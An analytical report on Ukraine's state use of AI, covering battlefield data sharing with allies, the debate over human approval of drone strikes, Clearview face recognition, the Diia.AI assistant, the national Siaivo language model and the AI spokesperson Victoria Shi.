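On 12 March the government opened battlefield data to allies as well. Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko called the scheme an experimental project that would let partners train models without direct access to sensitive databases, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026). Cabinet Resolution No. 310 sets the rules, and Delta's developers built the platform, Avengers Labs. By August the first defence companies had signed licences. Applicants must have no Russian owners or managers, no business in Russia or the occupied territories, and no sanctions against them. These published criteria do not cover what a company may later do with its model.

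The core of Avengers Labs is a set of five million frames in which people have marked and labelled the objects. In *Enter the killer robots*, a New York Times profile of Fedorov from May 2026, Kramer describes them as videos, which would make the collection far larger. At 25 frames a second, the frames would make about 56 hours of continuous film. They come from tens of thousands of flights, so they are more varied than 56 hours of continuous film would be, but they are still a tiny sample of the two million hours. A private company would struggle to reproduce the labelling.

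Germany gained access to Delta data in April, and Britain became the first foreign partner in Avengers Labs on 24 August (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). A month later, Britain's defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects. The companies work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset. The Ukrainian side anonymises the data and releases it after a delay (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). Denmark followed with a letter of intent in November (Singsit, 2026, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*).

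### A1's first months

The ministry's own AI centre, A1, is meant to turn combat data into tools for army units. It opened in March 2026 with British government support. According to Ukrinform's *Ukraine's defense minister outlines key priorities for A1 Defense AI Center*, Fedorov's priorities for it included drones and ground robots that work without GPS and with "minimal human involvement", simulations for testing new products, and software that predicts enemy actions. He also wanted it to cut bureaucracy in procurement, audits and personnel management.

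The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defense AI Center "A1"* describes first results that are organisational. The centre has hired a team and is developing infrastructure and common data standards, but the paper names no finished tool and gives no measured effect at the front. The centre's heads, Danylo Tsvok and Dmytro Ovcharenko, both came from the digital ministry's WINWIN centre, where they had also worked on defence projects. This is some evidence that WINWIN's military work moved to A1 with them.

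### What Ukraine gains and risks by sharing

Kyiv wants to keep its allies' interest and funding in the fifth year of the full-scale war, Hunder (2026) wrote for Reuters in *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*. It has combat data, which few others can offer. Under the terms Kramer describes, Ukraine also receives the models that companies train. Old footage loses value as Russian equipment changes, so partners have a reason to return for new data, which gives Ukraine a better bargaining position than selling an archive once.

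So far, Ukraine has mostly received promises in return for its data. Britain offered help from its universities, researchers and companies. The first pilot project will turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that protect British bases "from protestors and hostile actors", and the second explores low-power chips for drones and robots, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. Neither project has yet given Ukrainian units a better detection model. The British government had also just allowed the missile maker MBDA to release classified information so that Ukraine could assemble SCALP missiles. DroneXL describes this as part of what Ukraine got in exchange for the data, though the British announcement does not make either conditional on the other.

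The sensor project also puts data from the war to a use far from their original purpose. A system developed with Ukrainian data will watch for protesters in Britain, and the British government suggests that prisons and railways could use it later.

The secure platform reduces the risk of leaks but does not remove it, because a trained model has to leave the platform to be useful. Anyone who obtained a copy could test camouflage against it until the model no longer detected the hidden objects. Ukrainian developers encrypt the software aboard their drones to make copying harder. The ministry's controls also don't cover all the footage in circulation. The American start-up Enabled Intelligence offers over half a million hours of it through its own library, according to *Over half a million hours of drone footage* (Hubina, 2026).

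Dependence on foreign companies is a clearer problem for the Dataroom than for Avengers Labs. If Palantir changed its terms or withdrew, Ukraine would have to rebuild a service that more than 100 developers use. Palantir's role is also growing. Fedorov told Kramer in May that the company was helping to analyse air attacks, process intelligence and plan strikes deep inside Russia. The state has more control over Avengers Labs, which the ministry's own engineers developed.

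The footage used to train the models shows soldiers jumping aside and drivers swerving as drones attack them, according to UNITED24 Media. The people filmed had no say in this use. The ministry anonymises the data to protect personnel who are still fighting, which is a narrower aim than protecting the dignity of everyone filmed. Detection models threaten privacy less than the face-recognition service Clearview AI does, because they label a figure as infantry without identifying the person. But they may learn how people try to escape. Fedorov's aides told Kramer that the technology was focused mostly on equipment. A month later, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine listed the detection of concealed personnel among the uses of AI at the front.

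### The rule that a person decides

Ukraine officially fields no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, says Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). He adds that Ukraine prohibits AI during the final stage of interception. Taken literally, this ban would outlaw the automatic guidance that the ministry tests and recommends for purchase. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban, on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans, which better fits the ministry's practice.

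Mako does not name a law or order that contains the rule. In 2025 CSIS found that Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of autonomy or autonomous weapons, and that Ukrainians often used "autonomous" for any unmanned system with some automatic functions. Officials can therefore advertise drones as autonomous while denying that they have autonomous weapons, without contradicting any agreed definition.

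The phrase "human in the loop" is used loosely. The Cipher Brief uses it for a system that needs a person's authorisation before it applies force. If a person only supervises and can intervene, the human is "on the loop". CSIS describes Ukrainian practice as human in the loop, partly because operators can override the machine. An override is a weaker safeguard than required approval, because the strike goes ahead if the operator is distracted or cut off by jamming.

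The ministry's description of Avengers Labs lists two of the most common ways to use models trained on the data. The first is automatic guidance to a target that an operator has chosen. In the second, a machine enters a designated area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The ministry does not specify whether that logic requires the machine to wait for approval, which would satisfy the official rule, or to attack without it, in which case a person has chosen only the area.

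### One click against a Shahed

In June 2026, Fedorov presented an interceptor drone that needs little human input. It brought down a Russian Shahed in Kharkiv region with 95% of the process automated, from launch to destruction, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*. The operator selected the target in the software with one click, and the drone then flew towards it, recognised it on approach and steered into it.

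Fedorov did not explain what the 95% measures, which could be steps, time or workload. But the remaining 5% includes the choice of target, which the rule reserves for a person. The ministry nevertheless described such interceptors as destroying Shaheds "autonomously".

There is a good case for automating even the approval of each interception. Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 drones reach 500–600 km/h, so each covers about 1.5 km in ten seconds, and they may arrive in large numbers. Another Ukrainian interceptor, Octopus, is designed to attack without approval for each target, according to The Cipher Brief. The Cipher Brief argues that waiting for a person during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than letting a supervised machine fire under rules set in advance. The targets are also unmanned, so a correct interception kills nobody aboard, though the software could still mistake a friendly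 aircraft for an enemy one. This reasoning doesn't apply to a drone that hunts soldiers on the ground.

### The test near Chasiv Yar

At a press event organised by Ukraine's embassy in London in June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about a test of fully autonomous drones, according to *Ukraine’s one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). His current company had no part in the test, which he said took place about two years earlier.

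In Kokhanovskyy's account, a Ukrainian unit sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They flew 3–5 km in about ten minutes, dev.ua reports, then switched to a "Terminator mode" in which AI searched for targets and attacked them. The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found that the targets hit included "a couple of soldiers and one truck", according to Glavnoe. Kokhanovskyy was not there, and he said the system never went into wider use.

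This is a specific claim from a named person in the industry, and it is technically plausible because the drones needed only navigation, detection and guidance software that developers already had in some form. But Kyiv has not confirmed it, and the account is second-hand. The later flight could show bodies and a damaged truck, but not what had caused the damage, because both sides were also using artillery and piloted drones in the sector. Nor could it show how many of the ten drones attacked anything or how the software had classified its targets. A test of this kind likely took place, but this is not proven, and the claim that it killed people is an inference.

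Better evidence may never appear, because drones that fly without a link to an operator leave no video of what they attacked. Mako warns that this makes violations of the law of war harder to verify and easier to deny.

### The argument over human approval

Fedorov has moved towards machine decisions gradually. In July 2025, as digital minister, he wanted drone operators to work from any city in the country, because the Russian unit Rubicon was hunting them near the front. He said in RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* that autonomy would come "eventually", but acknowledged that fully autonomous drones might be years away. In March 2026, as defence minister, he still spoke of machines that would "help inform decisions on the battlefield", according to the Ukrainian defence ministry's *Ukraine is the first country in the world*.

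Two months later he went further, telling Kramer, "The world needs security, and only autonomous weapons can ensure it." He compared them to nuclear weapons, which protect the countries that have them. He expected that robots would eventually do all the fighting and that no people would remain in the zone around the front line. According to Kramer, he also envisions machines someday making lethal decisions on their own.

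The best argument for this view is that commanders need not risk soldiers on tasks that machines can take over. According to The Cipher Brief, one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week, many front-line units have only 50–60% of their authorised strength, and evacuating the wounded takes one to three days. If a drone needs human permission to strike, jamming its link makes it useless when the army needs it most, and Russia may not accept the same restriction. Fedorov's comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker, because nuclear weapons are hard to make and software spreads easily. Both sides would probably soon have autonomous weapons, and having them would not make either side safe.

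Ukrainian officers and manufacturers have mostly stopped short of automating the decision to attack. Those interviewed by CSIS wanted as much autonomy as would help in combat but left that decision to people, partly because the software was known to struggle with weather and camouflage. Errors matter more in this war than elsewhere because both armies use vehicles of the same Soviet designs. A pilot who recognises a friendly crew can call off the attack, but nobody can stop a drone without a link. Even Kokhanovskyy's next project, a battery of 64 interceptor drones, requires a person at the last step, according to an article in Small Wars Journal (2026).

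Critics doubt, on legal and ethical grounds, that having a person approve a strike at the last step is enough. The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against the military gain and take precautions. Mako argues that these are human judgements, and that once a machine makes them, it becomes unclear whether the programmer, manufacturer, commander or state is responsible. The International Committee of the Red Cross opposes lethal systems without meaningful human control, as DroneXL noted when Ukraine opened its data to allies. The Cipher Brief adds that approval can become a formality when tired operators confirm suggestions they have no time to check.

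Critics suspect that Ukrainians are rubber-stamping targets because there are 12,000 identifications a week, or one every 50 seconds. That is too many for one person, but a hundred reviewers would have about 17 a day each, so the total doesn't show rubber-stamping. It would be more useful to know how many targets each operator reviews during an assault and how often operators reject what the software proposes. The Cipher Brief recommends treating approval rates near 100% under heavy load as a warning sign. Without such figures, neither the ministry's assurance nor the critics' suspicion can be checked.

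The essay's solution is to let supervised machines handle fast air defence and to keep people in real control of slower, more serious decisions. This fits what is known about Ukraine's weapons better than a promise that a person approves every shot. It is unclear whether the government will move in that direction. According to Tom's Hardware, other officials at the London event indicated that decision-makers were discussing with defence companies how to loosen the ban.

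### Ukraine in the UN talks

Ukraine takes the same position abroad as in its official rule. According to Mako, it participates in the talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and has supported resolutions that emphasise the human role in the use of force. The talks have not yet produced binding rules, and because they work by consensus, a single state can hold them up.

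Russia did so at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. A dispute over observers' rights disrupted the opening day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia was still stalling on 20 November as the deadline approached, Euronews reported in *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026). By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

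Ukraine's support for a human role does not by itself place it among those 98. A government can believe that people must decide whether to strike and still resist a treaty, especially if it expects to obey the treaty while fighting an enemy that won't.

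## AI in public life: face recognition, state services and the city app

Most Ukrainians encounter the state's AI away from the front, at checkpoints, on the Diia portal or in consular videos. Mistakes there are usually easier to correct than a mistaken drone strike, but a false match at a checkpoint can still endanger someone. Foreign companies supply much of the technology, as they do for the army.

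### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, makes software that compares a photograph of a face with images copied from public web pages. It returns the closest matches with links to those pages, where an official may find a name, home town or social-media profile. Days after the invasion, Hoan Ton-That, then the company's chief executive, offered Ukraine free access and training, according to Bergengruen's *Ukraine’s ‘Secret Weapon’ Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company*. He demonstrated the software to defence officials in early March 2022. Clearview's database already held over two billion images from Russian social media, which made it useful against an enemy whose fingerprints and DNA Ukraine did not have.

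Officials first used it mainly to identify dead Russian soldiers and prisoners. Later uses included finding infiltrators at checkpoints, helping citizens who had lost their documents and building cases against alleged collaborators. The Interior Ministry listed dead soldiers on a website where relatives could search for them. The IT Army, a volunteer hacking group, contacted families directly. The Washington Post reported in April 2022 that the group had told relatives of 582 dead Russians about the deaths, in some cases by sending photographs of the corpses. These messages may tell families what the Russian authorities are hiding, but they also use grief as a weapon, and a false match would lead the group to tell parents that a living son was dead.

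Use grew quickly. In the first weeks, five agencies had 200 accounts and ran over 5,000 searches, according to *Seeing Through the Fog of War*, a summary of reporting by The New York Times. Soon afterwards, FindBiometrics reported more than 8,600 searches on dead or captured Russians. By November 2023, more than 1,500 officials in 18 agencies had access, and Bergengruen reports at least 350,000 searches and over 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials identified. That is about one identification for every 1.5 searches, a remarkably high rate given that officials also used the tool on Ukrainians. The company supplied the number of searches, and there is no sign that anyone independent checked the matches.

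The best case for Clearview comes from its use on a smaller scale, where investigators had time to check a match against other evidence. Prosecutors responsible for Crimea used it to find 198 missing Ukrainian children in Russia or occupied territory, and to identify the adults who had taken them in. The same office identified more than 70 members of a pro-Russian militia, some of whom the authorities arrested when they entered Ukrainian-held territory.

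A soldier at a checkpoint has much less time, and ZME Science warned early in the war that a misidentification there could get an innocent person killed. Clearview advertises 99.85% accuracy. Suppose this means the software wrongly flags only 0.15% of innocent people. If 10,000 people passed a checkpoint and ten were infiltrators, it would flag about 15 innocent people along with the ten, so most of those flagged would be innocent. Accuracy may also be lower for blurred photographs or damaged faces.

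Ton-That told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that users had to enter a case number and a type of crime, that an administrator in each agency could see their searches, and that Clearview could withdraw access. These controls cover searches but do little about what a user does with the name afterwards.

None of the people in Clearview's database had agreed to be included. Several European countries had found the company's practices illegal, which is awkward for a government that wants to join the European Union. Tetiana Avdieieva, a lawyer at Digital Security Lab Ukraine, told Bergengruen she feared that the authorities could later use such services against activists. Her worry about use beyond the war was partly justified in 2023, when the State Bureau of Investigation described using Clearview to identify drug dealers. Fedorov had also named customs and banking as areas where the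 state could adopt it.

Evidence since 2025 is more about Clearview than about Ukraine. Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* reports that the company's database had grown to 60 billion faces by June 2026, and finds that European data protection law has so far done little to restrain it. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a prototype that could extend a face search to a person's background and associates. Clearview is also fighting a fine in Britain, where it argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, 2026). Ukrainian agencies may therefore end up with a more intrusive tool or lose it altogether. It is unclear how many of them still use it, and on what terms.

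### Diia.AI

Diia.AI, the assistant on the Diia portal, opened to the public in September 2025. At launch it ran on Gemini, Google's commercial language model. Its most useful function is to complete a service inside the chat, so the user doesn't have to find the right form. A user types "Get an income certificate", and the assistant fills in the data and sends the document to the user's email and portal account, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026). Because a language model can invent a plausible income, the safest design uses it only to understand the request and takes every figure on the certificate from state records. The certificate would still repeat any mistake in those records.

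More than 200,000 people had used the assistant by February 2026, though the number of certificates issued may differ. The ministry says a separate AI consultant, which answers support questions about more than 165 services, has helped over a million people. It also says the consultant resolves over 90% of enquiries and replies in about five seconds. The ministry does not define "resolves", so the figure could include people who gave up or followed wrong advice. Neither system has a published error rate. Officials could produce one by checking a random sample of answers against the rules for each service.

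In July 2026 the ministry added a voice mode, built with the speech company ElevenLabs. People who see poorly or find typing difficult can use it to ask about their insurance record or order an income certificate. Users must switch the mode on in their profile settings, and the portal saves the conversation as text, according to InternetUA's *Голосовий помічник у Дія.AI* (2026). Users can rate each answer, and these ratings help developers find bad answers but don't reveal errors that users fail to notice.

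Conversations about income or social insurance can reveal a good deal about a person, so users who consent to the voice mode also need to know what data Google and ElevenLabs receive, where they process it and how long they keep it. The ministry's public descriptions of the service don't give these details.

The state is adding more AI assistants. In June 2026 the government allowed AI in the software that staff use at Diia Centres, the offices where people apply for services in person. The Justice Ministry launched an assistant, Leksa, which covers 176 services from birth registration to inheritance, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *AI-асистентка Мін’юсту надає інформацію про 176 державних послуг* (2026). Several assistants now answer questions about overlapping services, so all of them have to be updated when the rules change.

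### Siaivo, the national language model

The state hopes to rely less on foreign models by having its own, which Diia users voted to name Siaivo ("radiance"). Digital State UA's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model* sets out the official case that Ukraine should control its data and be able to run AI services without foreign infrastructure. Roman Kyslyi, the digital ministry's Chief AI Officer, said in a June 2026 interview with 24 Канал that more Ukrainian training data would reduce the share of Russian propaganda in what models learn.

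Kyslyi also acknowledged that Ukraine can hardly match the answers of the largest models from OpenAI or Anthropic. He said that small open models such as Google's Gemma 4 already give decent answers and would have the right context if connected to the right sources. If so, connecting good public databases to an existing model might deliver much of the benefit of a new one. Kyslyi considered keeping personal data in Ukraine more important than the quality of the answers. This requires a model that runs in the country, but it doesn't have to be a new one.

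Siaivo is based on Gemma, a family of Google models. Others can download and adapt the models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The first change is to the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces, or tokens, that the model reads and writes. Standard tokenizers split Ukrainian words into too many tokens, which makes the model slower and more expensive to run.

*Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl, 2025) tested an extended tokenizer on a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. The tokenizer raised the average amount of text per token from 2.98 to 4.44, so the same Ukrainian text needs about a third fewer tokens, and the model runs almost 50% faster. Because the old model doesn't initially know what the new tokens mean, the researchers trained numerical representations for them until the model's attention layers, which relate each token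 to the text before it, behaved much as they had with the old tokenizer. This restores the model's existing abilities but adds little new knowledge of Ukrainian, which has to come from further training on Ukrainian texts.

Collecting those texts has been the hardest part. InternetUA reported in August that about 90 institutions are contributing and that the state archives alone have handed over more than 10 terabytes, some of it still only on paper. More than 70 experts assess the results for language, culture and history, law and ethics, and technical quality.

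Outsiders will also be able to compare Siaivo with other models through a public ranking that the WINWIN centre, the Ukrainian Catholic University and the language-technology group lang-uk opened in August 2026. The ranking covers tasks such as translation, summaries and school-exam questions, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Якість роботи LLM з українською мовою почали оцінювати за єдиною методикою* (2026). The centre will help judge a model that it commissioned, but others can repeat the tests using the published code and data.

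Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest telecommunications company, is leading and paying for the development of the model, which it will then transfer to the state. This saves the state money in wartime. The company gains experience it can use in its own business, which may soon include AI computing. In June it announced plans with the state to build AI computing capacity inside Ukraine (Lo Nostro and Marchandon, 2026, *Ukraine plans domestic AI computing capacity with Kyivstar*). The drawback is that the ministry has promised a public service whose budget and staff it doesn't control.

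The release date has moved by more than a year since Digital State UA's *Ukraine Joins Global AI Race with Its Own Language Model* gave the first one:

| Announced | Plan |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | First version by December 2025 |
| March 2026 | Open test by late spring 2026 |
| June 2026 | Development finished by mid-November 2026 |
| August 2026 | Test version by the end of December, public access in January 2027 |

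The developers said in June that they were building the model in two stages, Економічна правда reported. They first trained a model with 4 billion parameters to rehearse the whole process, because mistakes in a larger one would cost much more. This was sensible but hardly compatible with the original deadline. The small prototype entered a closed test in June 2026. It was built on Gemma 3, according to dev.ua's *The Ukrainian language model "Syayvo" has begun to be tested*, whereas Економічна правда's *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво"* names Gemma 4 as the base. The developers may have switched to the newer version for the full model.

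On 9 November the team was still looking for volunteers to check automatically recognised text against scans of the original documents, according to InternetUA. So some of the training data still needed correction less than two months before the test version was due, although the developers may be saving those documents for a later version.

It is also uncertain where people will use Siaivo. Earlier plans made it the basis for Diia.AI and an assistant in the school app Mriia. In August, Ferchuk said she did not think the model would be connected with Diia. She was answering a question about how the public would get access, so Siaivo could still be used in Diia.AI later.

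### What MamayLM and Lapa already offer

Two other Ukrainian models built on Gemma are already available. INSAIT, an institute at Sofia University in Bulgaria, makes MamayLM. Version 1.0 had more than 54,000 downloads by the time INSAIT released version 2.0. The newer version has up to 27 billion parameters and comes with a free public chat. Researchers at Lviv Polytechnic, the Ukrainian Catholic University, AGH University of Krakow and Kyiv Polytechnic Institute built Lapa. They replaced 80,000 of the 250,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, and Lviv Polytechnic reports that the model needs a third fewer tokens for the same tasks, close to the reduction that Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl measured.

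The best evidence that such adaptation works comes from Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*. They wrote 1,444 pairs of sentences that differ in one place, so that only one follows standard Ukrainian. A model scores a point when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Many pairs test the vocative, the form used to address someone (the name Oleh becomes "Olezhe"). Others test calques, phrases copied from Russian.

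| Share of pairs correct | Gemma 3, 4B | MamayLM, 4B | Gemma 3, 12B | Lapa, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 77% | 87% | 80% | 89% |
| Vocative | 25% | 51% | 27% | 56% |
| Calques from Russian | 77% | 94% | 85% | 95% |
| Case after verbs | 83% | 73% | 78% | 78% |

The gains are large where Gemma was weak, which matters for a government assistant that addresses citizens by name. The vocative scores look poor even after adaptation, partly because the correct forms are often longer and so tend to get a lower total probability. When Babarytskyi and colleagues corrected for length, Lapa reached 95%. MamayLM got six fewer sentences out of 60 right on case after verbs, which could be chance.

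Some errors survived because they are common in Ukrainian writing, and training on more web text only teaches a model to repeat them. Siaivo's official and archival texts could help if their authors wrote more carefully. The test used short, artificial sentences and covered only models with downloadable weights, so it can't show whether MamayLM or Lapa writes better Ukrainian than Gemini, which Diia.AI used at launch.

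Siaivo can be "sovereign" only in a limited sense. Once Ukraine has downloaded Gemma's weights, it can run and change the model in its own data centres, and Google cannot switch off that copy. This gives Ukraine more independence than a service such as Gemini, which Google can alter or withdraw. But Google chose Gemma's design and most of its training data, and Ukraine will depend on Google, or another developer of open models, for the next generation. The project also planned to use Google Cloud's Vertex AI platform while keeping sensitive national data in Ukraine, according to Total Telecom. Siaivo can give the state control over its data and its copy of the model, but MamayLM and Lapa can already give it much the same control, so Siaivo will have to justify its cost with better texts, better answers or more reliable support.

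### Victoria Shi

The Foreign Ministry introduced Victoria Shi, an AI-generated spokesperson for consular affairs, on 1 May 2024. The surname comes from the Ukrainian abbreviation for artificial intelligence. Software generates the spokesperson's moving image and voice, which the developers modelled on the singer Rosalie Nombre with her consent. Ministry staff write and check the text, so the software can't make up a consular rule as a chatbot might.

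Dmytro Kuleba, then foreign minister, said the ministry's AI spokesperson was meant to save diplomats time. It probably saves little, because staff still write and approve every statement, and a written notice would carry the same information. The spokesperson appeared about a week after Ukraine suspended most consular services for men of military age abroad. Many of those men had questions about their own cases, which a recorded video could not answer.

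Using a synthetic face also makes the ministry's statements easier to fake. Anyone with similar software can produce a convincing video of Victoria Shi, and no real person can come forward to deny the words. Ukraine already knew this danger from March 2022, when Zelenskyy appeared to tell soldiers to surrender in a fake video. Each Shi video therefore carries a QR code linking to the text of the statement on the ministry's website. A missing code or a different text is a reason to distrust the video.

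The check works only for viewers who scan the code and look at the address it opens. A forger can add a code that leads to a copy of the ministry's site, and people who see a short clip on social media may never scan anything. Going directly to the ministry's website is safer than relying on the code.

Victoria Shi's role was limited to consular news, so it never replaced that of the ministry's human spokesperson. Kuleba left office in September 2024, and it is uncertain whether the ministry still uses Victoria Shi regularly.

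### Kyiv Digital

Kyiv Digital is run by the city administration and is separate from Diia. The app began in 2021 as a way to pay for public transport and parking. After the invasion the city added air-raid alerts and a map of shelters, and residents have voted in the app on matters such as new names for streets linked to Russia. City officials have counted more than two million users. That total can include people who have left Kyiv, so it doesn't show how many residents an alert reaches.

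None of the city app's core functions needs AI. The app passes on air-raid alerts declared by officials, takes ordinary payments for tickets and counts votes in polls. Its user numbers therefore shouldn't count towards Kyiv's use of AI.

Reliability matters more than intelligence for the alerts. They depend on electricity, servers and phone networks, all of which Russia attacks. When hackers shut down Kyivstar's network in December 2023, its subscribers could not receive alerts on their phones unless they had Wi-Fi or another operator's SIM card. Street sirens are still needed for such outages and for people who don't carry a smartphone.
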